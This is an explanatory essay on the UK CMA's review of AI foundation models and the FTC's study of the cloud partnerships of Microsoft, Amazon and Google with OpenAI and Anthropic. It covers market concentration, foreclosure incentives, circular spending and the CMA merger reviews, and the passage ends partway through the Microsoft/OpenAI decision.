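# Will a few AI models dominate? The UK and US competition inquiries into foundation models

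## What the two inquiries asked and what powers they had

A foundation model is an AI model trained on vast amounts of data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One model can run inside thousands of products, including search engines, office software and tools for drafting legal briefs. In 2023 competition authorities began to ask whether a few of these models, or the few firms that own them, could come to control the markets built on them.

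Two authorities examined parts of that question. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition and consumer protection authority, reviewed the whole field in 2023 and published an update in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Department of Justice, opened a study of three large partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024. Its staff reported a year later.

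Sarah Cardell and Marcus Bokkerink, the CMA's chief executive and chair, wrote in the launch document for its *AI Foundation Models* (2023) review that the internet and the smartphone first brought a burst of new companies. They warned that such a period can end in more concentrated market power if there are no clear rules to keep markets open. The CMA was particularly worried that firms in some industries might be unable to compete without foundation models, while a few large companies that faced too little competition decided who could use them.

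### From chips to applications

To train a foundation model, developers break the data into tokens, which for text are words or parts of words, and the model learns the statistical relationships between them. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, to improve its outputs. The first and largest round is called pre-training. The CMA's initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), gives examples of the computing power involved. Meta ran 2,048 Nvidia chips for 21 days to train a model with 65 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia ran 4,480 for 90 days to train one with 530 billion. Developers have since used much more computing power.

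Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task. Developers use it to make a model behave as users expect, often by having people rate its answers. Anyone with access to a model can also specialise it this way, for instance by training it on legal documents.

The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. Nvidia is the main supplier of the chips, and CUDA, its widely used software for programming them, works only with Nvidia hardware. Most developers cannot afford a data centre full of these chips, so they rent computing power from a cloud service provider, which here mainly means Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These three also design their own AI chips, which others cannot buy and can only rent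 time on through the designer's cloud.

The CMA called the part of this chain where foundation models are made and supplied "upstream", and every market in which firms use them "downstream". Downstream includes markets in which the model developers themselves sell products. Both terms recur throughout the debate.

A downstream firm can get access to a model in several ways. If the developer keeps the model closed, the firm usually sends requests to the developer's computers and pays by the amount of text processed. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, subject to the licence. Meta, for example, let most businesses use its Llama 2 model free of charge, but required a separate licence for any service with more than 700 million monthly users.

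Some companies operate at several stages of the supply chain, which is called vertical integration. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and puts them into its own search engine. In 2023, OpenAI had no cloud business and relied on Microsoft, an investor, for computing power. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into its products. The CMA treated such long-term partnerships as an alternative to outright ownership.

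Integration can make a product cheaper or better. It also gives a company a reason to consider foreclosure, meaning shutting rivals out by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers. A cloud provider with its own models might offer competing developers worse terms for scarce chips, and a model developer with its own legal software might offer other makers of legal software worse terms for its models. This does less damage when switching costs (the expense and the contractual, technical or other difficulties of changing supplier) are low, because a firm can then quickly move to another model.

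A general model serves many tasks, while a specialised one is built or tuned for a single field or task, but the distinction is not always clear. BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch with a wide range of financial data and kept for its own terminals, is clearly specialised. A general model that a law firm has fine-tuned on contracts is also specialised, though most of what it can do comes from someone else's pre-training.

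### Three claims that are easy to merge

People who say that a few AI models will dominate may mean any of the following:

- A few firms will make the leading models.
- General models will displace specialised ones.
- The owners of models will control the downstream markets that depend on them.

The claim about leading models concerns concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. US authorities generally measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US merger guidelines, defines the index as the sum of the squared market shares. The index reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, and the authorities call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Five equal firms give an index of 2,000 and six give 1,667, so a market of equal firms is highly concentrated if it has five or fewer.

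Take an invented case. Four developers supply every foundation model in use, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000,

far above the line. Now let 200 companies each license one of the four models, fine-tune it for some special purpose and sell the result, with 0.5% of downstream sales apiece. The downstream index is 200 × 0.5² = 50, which is about as dispersed as markets get. Upstream it is still 3,000. Specialised models are thriving in this world, and four firms stand behind all of them.

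(The figure of 50 flatters the downstream market a little. A hospital cannot replace a tool for reading scans with one for reviewing contracts, so a competition authority would probably divide the 200 applications into many smaller markets and look at each.)

If the 200 companies instead do no fine-tuning and simply send their customers' requests to a general model with some instructions attached, customers still see 200 specialised products. General models have completely displaced specialised models, yet neither index changes. General models could also displace specialised ones without any concentration. If twenty developers of general models each had 5% of the market, the upstream index would be only 500.

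Developers can gain control of downstream markets without any change in their shares of the model market. Suppose the developer with 40% of the model market supplies 80 of the 200 applications, then cuts off their access, launches its own product and keeps all their customers. It now has 40% of downstream sales, and the downstream concentration index rises from 50 to 1,630. If the developer with 30% then does the same to the 60 applications it supplies, the index reaches 2,515.

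This might not work for either developer. The 80 companies might switch to one of the other three models before they lost their customers. The developer would also lose the fees they used to pay, and might not earn enough from its own product to make up for them. A high upstream concentration index makes the manoeuvre seem more plausible, because the 80 have fewer alternatives, but it does not show that any developer has the ability or the incentive to try it.

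Nobody could make these calculations for real models in 2023. The CMA looked for systematic figures on usage, user numbers or revenue that would identify the market leaders, and found none. It did have a count of about 160 foundation models, drawn from research at Stanford University. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had made 51 of them, nearly a third. The count is a poor guide to market share because many of the models were proofs of concept that had never earned any money and perhaps never would.

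### The CMA's voluntary review

The CMA launched its review on 4 May 2023 with three themes: competition in developing foundation models, their effect on competition in other markets, and consumer protection. It gave interested parties until 2 June to respond. It also planned to review existing research, send short information requests to developers, suppliers, customers and investors, and meet some of them. It heard from more than 70 stakeholders, including developers, businesses that used the models, consumer and industry bodies, and academics.

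A legal commentary, Mondaq's *UK CMA Review of Competition and Consumer Protection Considerations in Artificial Intelligence*, places the CMA's review under section 5 of the Enterprise Act, which covers general reviews. Unlike a formal market study, the review had no statutory deadlines and did not give the CMA its main powers to compel information. It could have led to a market study and then to a market investigation, after which the CMA can order remedies as severe as breaking up a company. The CMA has since gained the power to designate a powerful digital firm as having strategic market status (SMS) and set rules for its conduct. When the review began, the government had promised this legislation but Parliament had not yet passed it.

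The weakness of a voluntary review is that the companies that know most about the market choose what to tell the regulator, and most of them have a stake in the answer. The CMA also said at the outset that it did not intend to publish summaries of the responses on its website, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much weight to give a remark from an unnamed stakeholder. In return, the review was quick and broad. The CMA published its report on 18 September 2023 and covered topics from training data to chatbots, but it left out copyright, effects on jobs, the risks of much more advanced AI and a detailed assessment of chip supply.

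For each theme, the CMA described a range of outcomes, from good to worrying, and looked for the factors that would push the market one way or the other. It did not try to predict who would win. A footnote to the short version of the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) calls the outcomes "necessarily stylised" and says the CMA does not assert that they will come about. Domination by a few firms was at one end of the range, so it is a mistake to cite the review as forecasting it.

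### The FTC's compulsory study

On 25 January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC chose these three partnerships because, according to public reports, they were the largest of their kind. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, said the study would examine whether investments by dominant companies "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition".

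The power came from section 6(b) of the FTC Act. A 6(b) study is an inquiry in which the FTC compels companies to answer questions without accusing them of breaking the law. Each company had 45 days to respond. The FTC asked for

- the agreements themselves, with documents explaining the strategic reasons for them;
- their practical effects, such as decisions on new products, rights of oversight and the topics of regular meetings;
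- the companies' analyses of competitive impact, including market shares and competitors;
- information on competition for the inputs that AI needs;
- whatever the companies had already given to other governments.

No company would volunteer most of this material. An internal paper explaining why a cloud provider wants a stake in a developer, written before any regulator asked, is better evidence of motive than a statement prepared for a consultation. So the FTC's evidence on the terms of these three deals is stronger than anything the CMA could gather through voluntary requests.

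It is also much narrower. The five companies that received the FTC's orders were all parties to the deals. The FTC sent no orders to rival developers, smaller cloud companies or businesses that buy access to models, which any foreclosure would have harmed. Staff had to combine or anonymise confidential details before publication, so readers often cannot tell which partnership contains a given term. Staff also said their work was less than a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally.

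Staff in the FTC's Office of Technology wrote the report, and its opinions are theirs rather than the Commission's. All five commissioners voted to release it. Two of them, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, issued statements concurring in part and dissenting in part.

The dates below come from the case page for the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) and from the publications of the FTC (2025).

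| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | The CMA launches its review |
| 18 September 2023 | The CMA publishes its initial report |
| 25 January 2024 | The FTC announces its orders to five companies |
| 11 April 2024 | The CMA publishes an update paper, with a technical report five days later |
| September 2024 | The FTC receives the last of the companies' evidence |
| 17 January 2025 | The FTC publishes the staff report |

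### What each design could reach

Both authorities used the word "market" loosely. The CMA noted that it had not carried out a market definition exercise, and FTC staff said they were not attempting to define an antitrust market. This matters because defining a market means deciding which products customers treat as substitutes. Until that is done, nobody can calculate market shares or a concentration index to compare with the 1,800 threshold. Neither inquiry set out to establish whether a company had broken the law, and neither found that one had.

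The CMA's inquiry touched on all three claims. Its theme on development covered how many firms could make leading models, and its theme on other markets covered control downstream. It also listed whether models would become highly general as an uncertainty. The FTC mostly examined the upstream question, by asking about access to computing power, engineers and information. Staff also asked about sales growth and expansion into new markets, and looked at how cloud companies put their partners' models into their own products. But they did not set out to forecast whether those companies would come to dominate downstream markets, and five companies' documents about three deals would have been limited evidence for such a forecast.

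## The CMA's review: what would decide whether a few models win

In its September 2023 report, the CMA posed six open questions about how companies develop foundation models and five about the markets that use them. The report describes a good outcome, in which several independent firms compete to make the leading models, some of them open-weight, and newcomers can get the inputs they need. In the bad outcome, a handful of firms control the inputs, keep their models closed and charge unfair prices.

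### Data and size

On data, the CMA asked whether developers would need proprietary data to compete. In 2023 most text and images for pre-training came free from the web. Meta's LLaMA, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained entirely on freely available sources. But researchers cited by the CMA thought developers might run out of high-quality public text within three years, and sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow were reportedly raising their prices for data.

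If private data became essential, its owners might sell it to every developer on equal terms. Competition would suffer more if companies held the most useful data from their other businesses. One stakeholder estimated that cleaning ordinary web data to a comparable standard would cost tens of millions of dollars. A search engine has an advantage even on the open web, because site owners who want to appear in its results are less likely to block its crawler. Court rulings against the use of copyrighted web pages would make privately owned data more valuable.

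Developers had observed that models improve with more parameters, training data and computing power. The largest models grew from hundreds of millions of parameters in 2018 to hundreds of billions, and OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million on GPT-4. If only ever-larger models could compete, few firms could afford to make them. Better training methods might keep the field open. Researchers had already built a model with 70 billion parameters that outperformed one with 280 billion, but they used more training data to do it, so a developer that saves on size may run into the data problem instead.

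The CMA added that concentration in pre-training might leave room for a diverse market in fine-tuned models. Researchers had turned LLaMA into the chatbots Koala for $100, Vicuna for $300 and Alpaca for $600. All three depended on Meta first training LLaMA, at an estimated computing cost of $4 million.

### How general will models become?

This was the closest the CMA came to asking whether one general model would displace many specialised ones. Some stakeholders expected models to become so good at so many tasks that customers would hardly need to adapt them. Instead of fine-tuning a model on contracts, a law firm could write careful instructions (prompt engineering) or have its software find the relevant documents and supply them with each question (retrieval augmentation). A small number of models could then meet most users' needs.

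Other stakeholders expected fine-tuned models to stay ahead on specific tasks. Many organisations hold data about their own field and could use it to make a specialised model at modest cost. The CMA also thought that general models might win in some downstream markets and specialised ones in others.

The CMA worried that general models might reduce demand for new and different ones, giving developers less reason to innovate. That would not necessarily happen, because three general models that customers can easily switch between might compete harder than thirty specialised models that each have no rivals in their field.

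Cost is a stronger reason to expect general models to gain ground. The CMA quoted estimates from the consulting firm BCG that a new cutting-edge model cost $50 million to $90 million or more, while fine-tuning one on complex proprietary data cost $1 million to $10 million or more. A company with a general model can spread the cost of building it over every market it serves, which economists call an economy of scope. A company that trains a model from scratch for one field has to recover the full cost from that field.

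Fine-tuning avoids most of that expense, but it leaves the specialist dependent on whoever made the underlying model. The CMA heard that firms have to pay for fine-tuning again to keep up with new versions. If a medical software company spends $5 million on fine-tuning and its supplier releases a better model every year, the company must either spend another $5 million a year or let the new general model catch up with its product. As general models improve, a specialised model has to be closer to the cutting edge to compete with them.

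The evidence on this question was thin. The CMA relied on what stakeholders expected and cited no test of a general model against a specialised one on the same task. Its main example of a specialised model that might outperform the most advanced models was Einstein GPT, for managing customer relations, and its source was the website of Salesforce, which sells it.

The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024) gave more examples of small models, including Orca-Math, which Microsoft made for mathematics by fine-tuning a model from the French developer Mistral. Stakeholders said that many uses did not need the full capability of the largest general models, and the CMA wanted businesses to be able to avoid paying for more capability than they needed. It still could not tell how widely businesses were using small or specialised models.

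### Good enough, early or open

The cost of the largest models matters more if customers need cutting-edge performance. A cheap model can sort customer reviews or write product descriptions. If most work is like that, smaller models limit what the leading developers can charge, and new firms can enter with less computing power and expertise. But if most customers insist on the best model and only one or two firms can make it, the market becomes concentrated even if many weaker models exist.

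Large companies and early entrants might keep their lead because they may have bought data and computing power before prices rose, and they have had more time to win customers and collect their feedback. But later entrants can learn from their predecessors' mistakes and build on open-weight models.

Many digital markets tip towards one firm because each new user makes the service better for the others. The CMA was not sure that foundation models work this way. One stakeholder said a model's performance is essentially fixed once training ends, so extra users do not immediately improve it. Each answer also uses computing power, so the cost of serving more people is not negligible. User feedback can improve the next model, but staff had to review it by hand first. Even so, one company with many users said it had not yet seen diminishing returns from such data.

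In 2023 the CMA considered it speculative that models could help their developers build better models. AI now writes most of the leading developers' code, so this possible source of a lasting lead deserves more weight than the CMA gave it. Rivals can buy coding tools too, which limits the advantage unless a developer keeps its best model to itself.

Open-weight models, which the CMA mostly called open-source, let a small company enter without paying for pre-training. The good outcome depends on someone continuing to release strong ones. Meta restricted the original LLaMA to research, then allowed most commercial use of Llama 2. Another prominent contributor told the CMA that it intended to stop developing foundation models. A company might also release open models to attract developers, then close later versions once those developers depend on it. By April 2024, the CMA reported, Mistral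 had put its newest models under paid commercial licences after starting with open ones. This is weak evidence that Mistral planned to do so from the start, since a young company also needs revenue.

### Reaching the customer

Downstream, the CMA first asked whether firms would keep a wide choice of models and be able to switch between them. In 2023 stakeholders said switching was fairly easy and firms could try several models before committing. When the CMA asked again for its update, most said they had not switched, so the early optimism was mostly about what firms thought they could do.

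Consumers might not choose the best service even when they are free to. People tend to stay with default settings, and Google and Microsoft can offer new AI features to their existing customers. But ChatGPT became the fastest-growing app in history even though OpenAI had little market presence. The CMA could not say whether enthusiasm for new services would outweigh the advantages of established companies.

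Consumers might also prefer one assistant that works across their email, documents and search, because it would be convenient and could adapt to how they write. But customers who left would have to start again with an assistant that had none of their data. Switching would be easier if they could take their data with them in a form the new service could use.

User data matters more for some products than others. In search, an answer that helps one person will probably help the next person with a similar question, so a service with many users can improve faster. An assistant that imitates one person's writing style gains much less from other people's data. Two stakeholders doubted that user data gave large services much of an advantage, because developers could not feed it straight into their models. An early lead would be harder to overturn if firms could later do this automatically and in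 real time, but the CMA was unable to examine whether they would be able to.

### When refusing a rival pays

The remaining downstream question was whether vertically integrated firms would have an incentive to foreclose their rivals. The CMA said they would if they expected more profit from trying to monopolise the downstream market than from supplying those rivals.

Take an invented case. A cloud company rents computing power to a developer whose chatbot competes with its own. Refusing to supply the developer would cost the cloud company £10 million a year in profit. The rival's customers would bring in £50 million a year in profit if all of them moved to the cloud company's chatbot. If a share *s* of them moves, its annual profit changes by

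£50 million × *s* − £10 million.

The result is positive when *s* is more than 20%. At 10% the company loses £5 million a year, and at 40% it gains £10 million.

The cloud company's gain or loss from refusal depends on the share of the rival's customers who move to its own product, which may be much smaller than the share who leave the rival. Suppose half of the rival's customers leave, but only a third of those choose the cloud company's chatbot. The cloud company then wins about 17% of the rival's customers and loses £1.7 million a year. If two-thirds of those who leave choose its chatbot, it wins 33% and gains £6.7 million. Refusal is therefore more tempting when customers have few alternatives. It achieves little if the rival can quickly rent computing power elsewhere.

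The threshold also depends on how much the cloud company earns from its rival. If refusal cost £40 million a year instead of £10 million, more than 80% of the customers would have to move to make it profitable. This is why the CMA looked at how companies would make money from AI. The more they earn by supplying models or computing power, the less reason they have to cut off a rival that pays them. In 2023 their ways of charging were still changing, so the CMA could not say in general whether they would have an incentive to refuse supply.

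(An outright refusal is also the crudest option. A company that offers slower service or worse terms may keep some of the £10 million and still push customers away from the rival.)

### What the evidence could show in 2023

The CMA counted 160 models. Anyone could freely access 68 of them, developers kept 60 entirely to themselves, and 31 had limited access, usually through the developer's own computers. The CMA's table gives no access type for the remaining model, Suno's Bark. Outsiders could therefore use well over half of the models in some form, but these figures don't show how many were good enough to be a real alternative to the leaders.

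Test scores give some idea of the gap between models. On MMLU, a set of questions covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9%, the highest of any open-weight model in the CMA's comparison and close to the 70.0% scored by OpenAI's older GPT-3.5. Many of the scores came from the developers themselves, and testing methods sometimes differed. A gap in test scores is also weak evidence about market share, since a customer with an easy task may not notice it. Without usage or revenue figures, the CMA could not tell whether the leaders were extending their lead.

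Investors were funding newcomers, though very unevenly. Mistral raised $113 million four weeks after its founding. OpenAI had raised $11.3 billion, more than seven times as much as Anthropic or Inflection AI, the next-largest start-ups on the CMA's list.

### What had changed by April 2024

Seven months later the CMA published its update, and its tone was more worried. It had moved from describing possible outcomes to warning that the sector was developing in ways that risked bad ones. The CMA named three risks:

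- Firms that control critical inputs, such as computing power, data or expertise, might restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition.
- Powerful incumbents might use their existing products, such as phones, search engines and office software, to steer customers' choice of AI services.
- Partnerships between key players might strengthen or extend the market power that some of them already had.

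The risks are linked because the same companies appear in all of them. A company that rents out computing power may also own a search engine or an office suite that AI could disrupt. It may then be able to hold back a challenger, and have reason to do so to protect that product as well as to win chatbot customers. In the invented case above, the cloud company would stand to gain more than the £50 million.

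The CMA charted the levels of the supply chain, from inputs to products, at which Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were active. The chart includes activity through partners and gives no market shares, so it doesn't show that the companies dominated those levels.

The CMA also identified more than 90 partnerships since 2019 between these five companies or Nvidia and firms that developed models, used them or supplied related tools. It defined partnerships broadly to include investments, supplies of computing power, data licences and agreements to offer a model through a cloud company's catalogue. Most of the partnerships did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. Some help a small developer find customers, so the total is a poor measure of control, and the terms of each deal matter much more.

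In 2023 the CMA proposed seven principles for the market: access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. It later merged flexibility into choice, because both were about letting customers decide how to use models and switch between them. It also amended fair dealing to say that firms should not use partnerships or vertical integration to insulate themselves from competition. The CMA urged firms to follow the six remaining principles, which created no new legal duties.

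On 23 July 2024 the heads of the CMA and the FTC issued a joint statement with their counterparts at the European Commission and the US Department of Justice's antitrust division. They raised similar concerns about control of inputs, the extension of existing market power and deals between key players, and they endorsed fair dealing, interoperability (different companies' products working together) and choice. They made no finding against any company, and each authority remained free to reach its own decisions.

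### Was the concern premature?

The CMA's own update contains some of the best reasons to think so. Developers had released more than 120 models since September 2023, and Google and Anthropic both claimed to have beaten GPT-4 on a range of tests. Some stakeholders saw a healthy diversity of models and expected it to last despite some consolidation. One thought the cost of switching was no worse than for other software or hardware. Most of the downstream markets had barely formed. In an official survey, only 15% of UK businesses were using any of the AI technologies it asked about, though 46% of the largest were. Stakeholders also warned that disproportionate regulation could reduce the diversity of models, especially open-weight ones.

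Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland, in *Competition between AI Foundation Models* (2023), likewise described competition between models as strong and dynamic, but they saw a role for the law in preventing a handful of companies from freezing the market.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued for early concern because the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less capable models. They wanted authorities to keep the market for the best models open to challengers and to stop any monopoly there from spreading downstream.

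A large number of models is weak evidence against this argument, because we would expect many competitors behind the frontier even if it were right. Several developers with similarly good models at the frontier are better evidence, and by April 2024 there were at least three. That could change if staying at the frontier came to cost more than all but one or two of them could raise. The CMA's concern about partnerships also still applies, since large cloud companies had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

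## The AI partnerships: what company documents and merger reviews showed

According to public figures compiled by FTC staff, by January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic. A large investment does not by itself give control, so staff read the contracts and the companies' internal documents to find out what else the investors had received for their money.

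### What the investors received

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all stood to gain if the developers they had invested in did well. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a right to some of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to a cap of $92 billion. The investors also had rights to a share of certain revenue. A cloud company with such rights still earns money when a customer chooses its partner's model over its own, so it has less reason to compete hard with that partner.

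The investors' rights of control varied. In at least one partnership, the investor's executives could consult with and advise the developer, and at least one investor got advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Some terms covered day-to-day business. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one developer could not launch a new model on its own service before offering it on its investor's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its own customers. This restriction benefits the investor's cloud customers, but it removes one of the developer's main ways of persuading businesses to buy from it directly.

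### Following one dollar

The developers also promised to buy computing power from their investors, an arrangement that FTC staff called circular spending. They took these amounts from public reports:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment after Amazon's latest $4 billion investment |
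| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, the same amount Amazon had initially invested. For each dollar it invests, Amazon receives a note that can convert into non-voting shares. Anthropic pays the dollar back to Amazon for computing power, and Amazon counts it as cloud revenue. If that computing power costs Amazon 60 cents to provide (a hypothetical figure), Amazon has bought a one-dollar claim on Anthropic for 60 cents, and Anthropic has a dollar's worth of computing power but none of the cash.

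A pension fund would have paid the full dollar for the same claim. The cloud company can therefore offer the developer better terms, and it loses less if the developer fails. One cloud provider noted internally that it could resell the infrastructure it built for its partner or use it itself.

The saving shrinks or disappears when chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid a dollar for the same computing time, Amazon gives up that dollar by serving Anthropic, so its claim costs a full dollar. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that almost everyone had less AI capacity than customers wanted. Staff also found that some partners' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, which would reduce the profit on each dollar, but they could not tell how those discounts compared with the ones other large customers negotiate privately.

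Even if the investor saves nothing, the commitment matters to other cloud providers because they cannot compete for the committed spending. Documents from more than one company suggested that the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although one company had said publicly that separate teams decided on each. One cloud provider listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

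### What the partners learned

Cloud companies gained access to technology and information that a supplier would not normally see. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers in each other's teams, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another saw weekly revenue trends and news about the developer's customers. Developers got technical support in return, and they helped design chips to suit their models. At least one also sought training data from its investor's products.

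The documents give conflicting evidence on whether only a few firms will make the leading models. One cloud company saw its partnership as a temporary measure until its own model could compete, so that deal might add a strong developer. But in at least one company, executives agreed that it made little sense to pay for both a partner's models and a similar effort of their own, so that deal might remove a competitor before it entered the market. Since staff did not name the companies, outsiders cannot check what each went on to do.

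### How the partnerships could cause harm

FTC staff listed three areas to watch. For each, they described a way the partnerships could harm competition, but they did not find that the partnerships had done so.

The first area was access to computing power and talent. A cloud company with a stake in one developer gains when that developer wins customers from another, so it may be more tempted to limit the other's access to chips. In the earlier example, a rival chatbot's customers were worth £50 million a year, and cutting it off cost the cloud company £5 million overall if only 10% of them moved to its own chatbot. Now suppose another 50% move to a partner in which it has a 30% stake, and that the partner earns as much from each customer. Its share of the partner's gain is

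30% × 50% × £50 million = £7.5 million,

and refusal now makes a profit of £2.5 million.

The partnerships could also harm competition among cloud providers. If the biggest developers commit their spending to three cloud companies, smaller providers lose the customers they need to expand. All developers, including those in the partnerships, could then have fewer cloud providers to choose from.

The companies' documents show that GPUs, the chips developers use for AI, were scarce. One cloud provider complained that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers". Another document, from 2023, described start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity but could not get it because they could not commit to long contracts. These documents are evidence that large customers crowded out small ones, but this would happen in a shortage even if no cloud company wanted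 to harm its partner's rivals.

Staff asked whether the partnerships might concentrate scarce engineers in a few firms. They also pointed to deals outside the study in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the chief executives of the start-ups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept. One respondent wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model.

The second area was switching costs. A developer that has promised to spend billions with one cloud provider cannot easily take a better offer elsewhere, so its provider has less reason to keep prices low and service good. Technical barriers also make switching harder. Amazon's software for its own AI chips works only with those chips, which developers can rent only from Amazon. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17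 months later.

The third was access to sensitive information. All three cloud companies sell models that may compete with their partners'. If a cloud company can see which of its partner's products are selling and how the partner builds its models, it can copy the successful products without taking the same risks. One respondent's internal document raised the danger of investors "cloning" their partners' research. Cloud companies also sell access to models from many developers outside the partnerships and can see how much customers use them, so those developers may be exposed too. Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue in 2024.

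Copying can also help customers, at least at first, by giving them another good model to choose from. It harms them later if developers invest less because they expect their investor to take the benefit.

### What the two commissioners rejected

Staff wrote that assessing the effect on competition would also require facts from other companies in the market.

Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that these limits were a reason not to publish the areas to watch at all. He voted to release the report because he thought the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked and the company documents added valuable detail. He also wanted the FTC to make sure large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat. But he called Section 5, which contains the areas to watch, speculation from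 a quick and narrow study. He advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also rejected Section 5 and shared Ferguson's concerns. She accepted that the report described the deals in more detail than anyone had before, and said it left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She also suggested future study of whether contracts between such companies might include terms that restrict users' speech. She and Ferguson joined each other's statements.

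Ferguson is right that nobody should cite Section 5 as a forecast. But it is still worth reading for the internal documents about chip shortages, which are evidence about the market at the time.

The FTC's inquiry into Microsoft is separate from the staff study. The agency's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which became public in September 2026, concerns risks to consumers.

### Five merger reviews in the UK

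While the FTC was gathering its evidence, the CMA was using its merger powers on some of the same deals. It can review a completed deal only if three conditions hold:

- Two businesses have come under common ownership or control.
- The target's UK turnover is high enough (more than £70 million in the Anthropic reviews), or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share.
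- No more than four months have passed since the deal took place or its main facts came to light, whichever is later.

Only when all three hold does the CMA decide whether the deal could substantially lessen competition.

Control has three levels. The lowest is material influence, which an investor has if it can materially influence how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy. This influence may come from votes, a board seat, or the company's dependence on the investor for money or supplies. The next level is de facto control, the ability to determine the company's policy, and the highest is a controlling interest.

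According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), a contract for computing power or for distributing models can create material influence over an AI developer if it makes the developer dependent on the other company, for instance through exclusivity. Mistral was not dependent on Microsoft, because it got most of its computing power elsewhere and sold its models through several platforms. Microsoft had no board seat or special veto, and its €15 million investment would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. In May 2024 the CMA decided that it had no power to review the deal.

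The CMA reached the same result for Google in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google had non-voting shares and no board seat. It could consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon and had several ways to sell its models. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact between them, most of it technical.

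The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that the deal did not meet the size thresholds for a merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service that met the 25% test, so the decision leaves open whether Amazon had material influence. Amazon had invested $4 billion by the time of the decision in September 2024, and it invested another $4 billion two months later. A test based on the previous year's sales can easily miss a developer that is small at the time of a deal but becomes large soon afterwards.

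Microsoft's deal with Inflection was the only one of the five that the CMA could review in full. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole Inflection team, including two co-founders, and paid for a licence to the company's technology. It did not buy the company, but the CMA, in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), treated the team and its know-how, together with the technology, as a business that Microsoft had acquired. Companies therefore cannot avoid UK merger control just by hiring another company's staff instead of buying the company.

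The deal met the 25% test, measured by visits to chatbot websites. The CMA counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. It then cleared the deal because losing Inflection as an independent company was unlikely to make much difference to competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few UK visits and had struggled to keep its users. Competitors could easily copy the features Inflection was developing, and potential business customers did not find its models more attractive than those of established rivals.

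### Why the OpenAI decision was not a clearance

In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA said it believed that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and Microsoft agreed. By the time the CMA investigated, it was too late to review that step, so it could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

The suspicion arose in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave. Within days the board agreed to take him back. The CMA concluded that he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff were also important to his return. Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was not decisive.

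The evidence on computing power was more troubling, because the CMA found that Microsoft could use its supply to put significant pressure on OpenAI. Conduct by Microsoft that the CMA's published text does not describe had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. This is stronger evidence of downstream harm than the FTC's areas to watch, because the effect had already happened, though it does not show how much customers lost.

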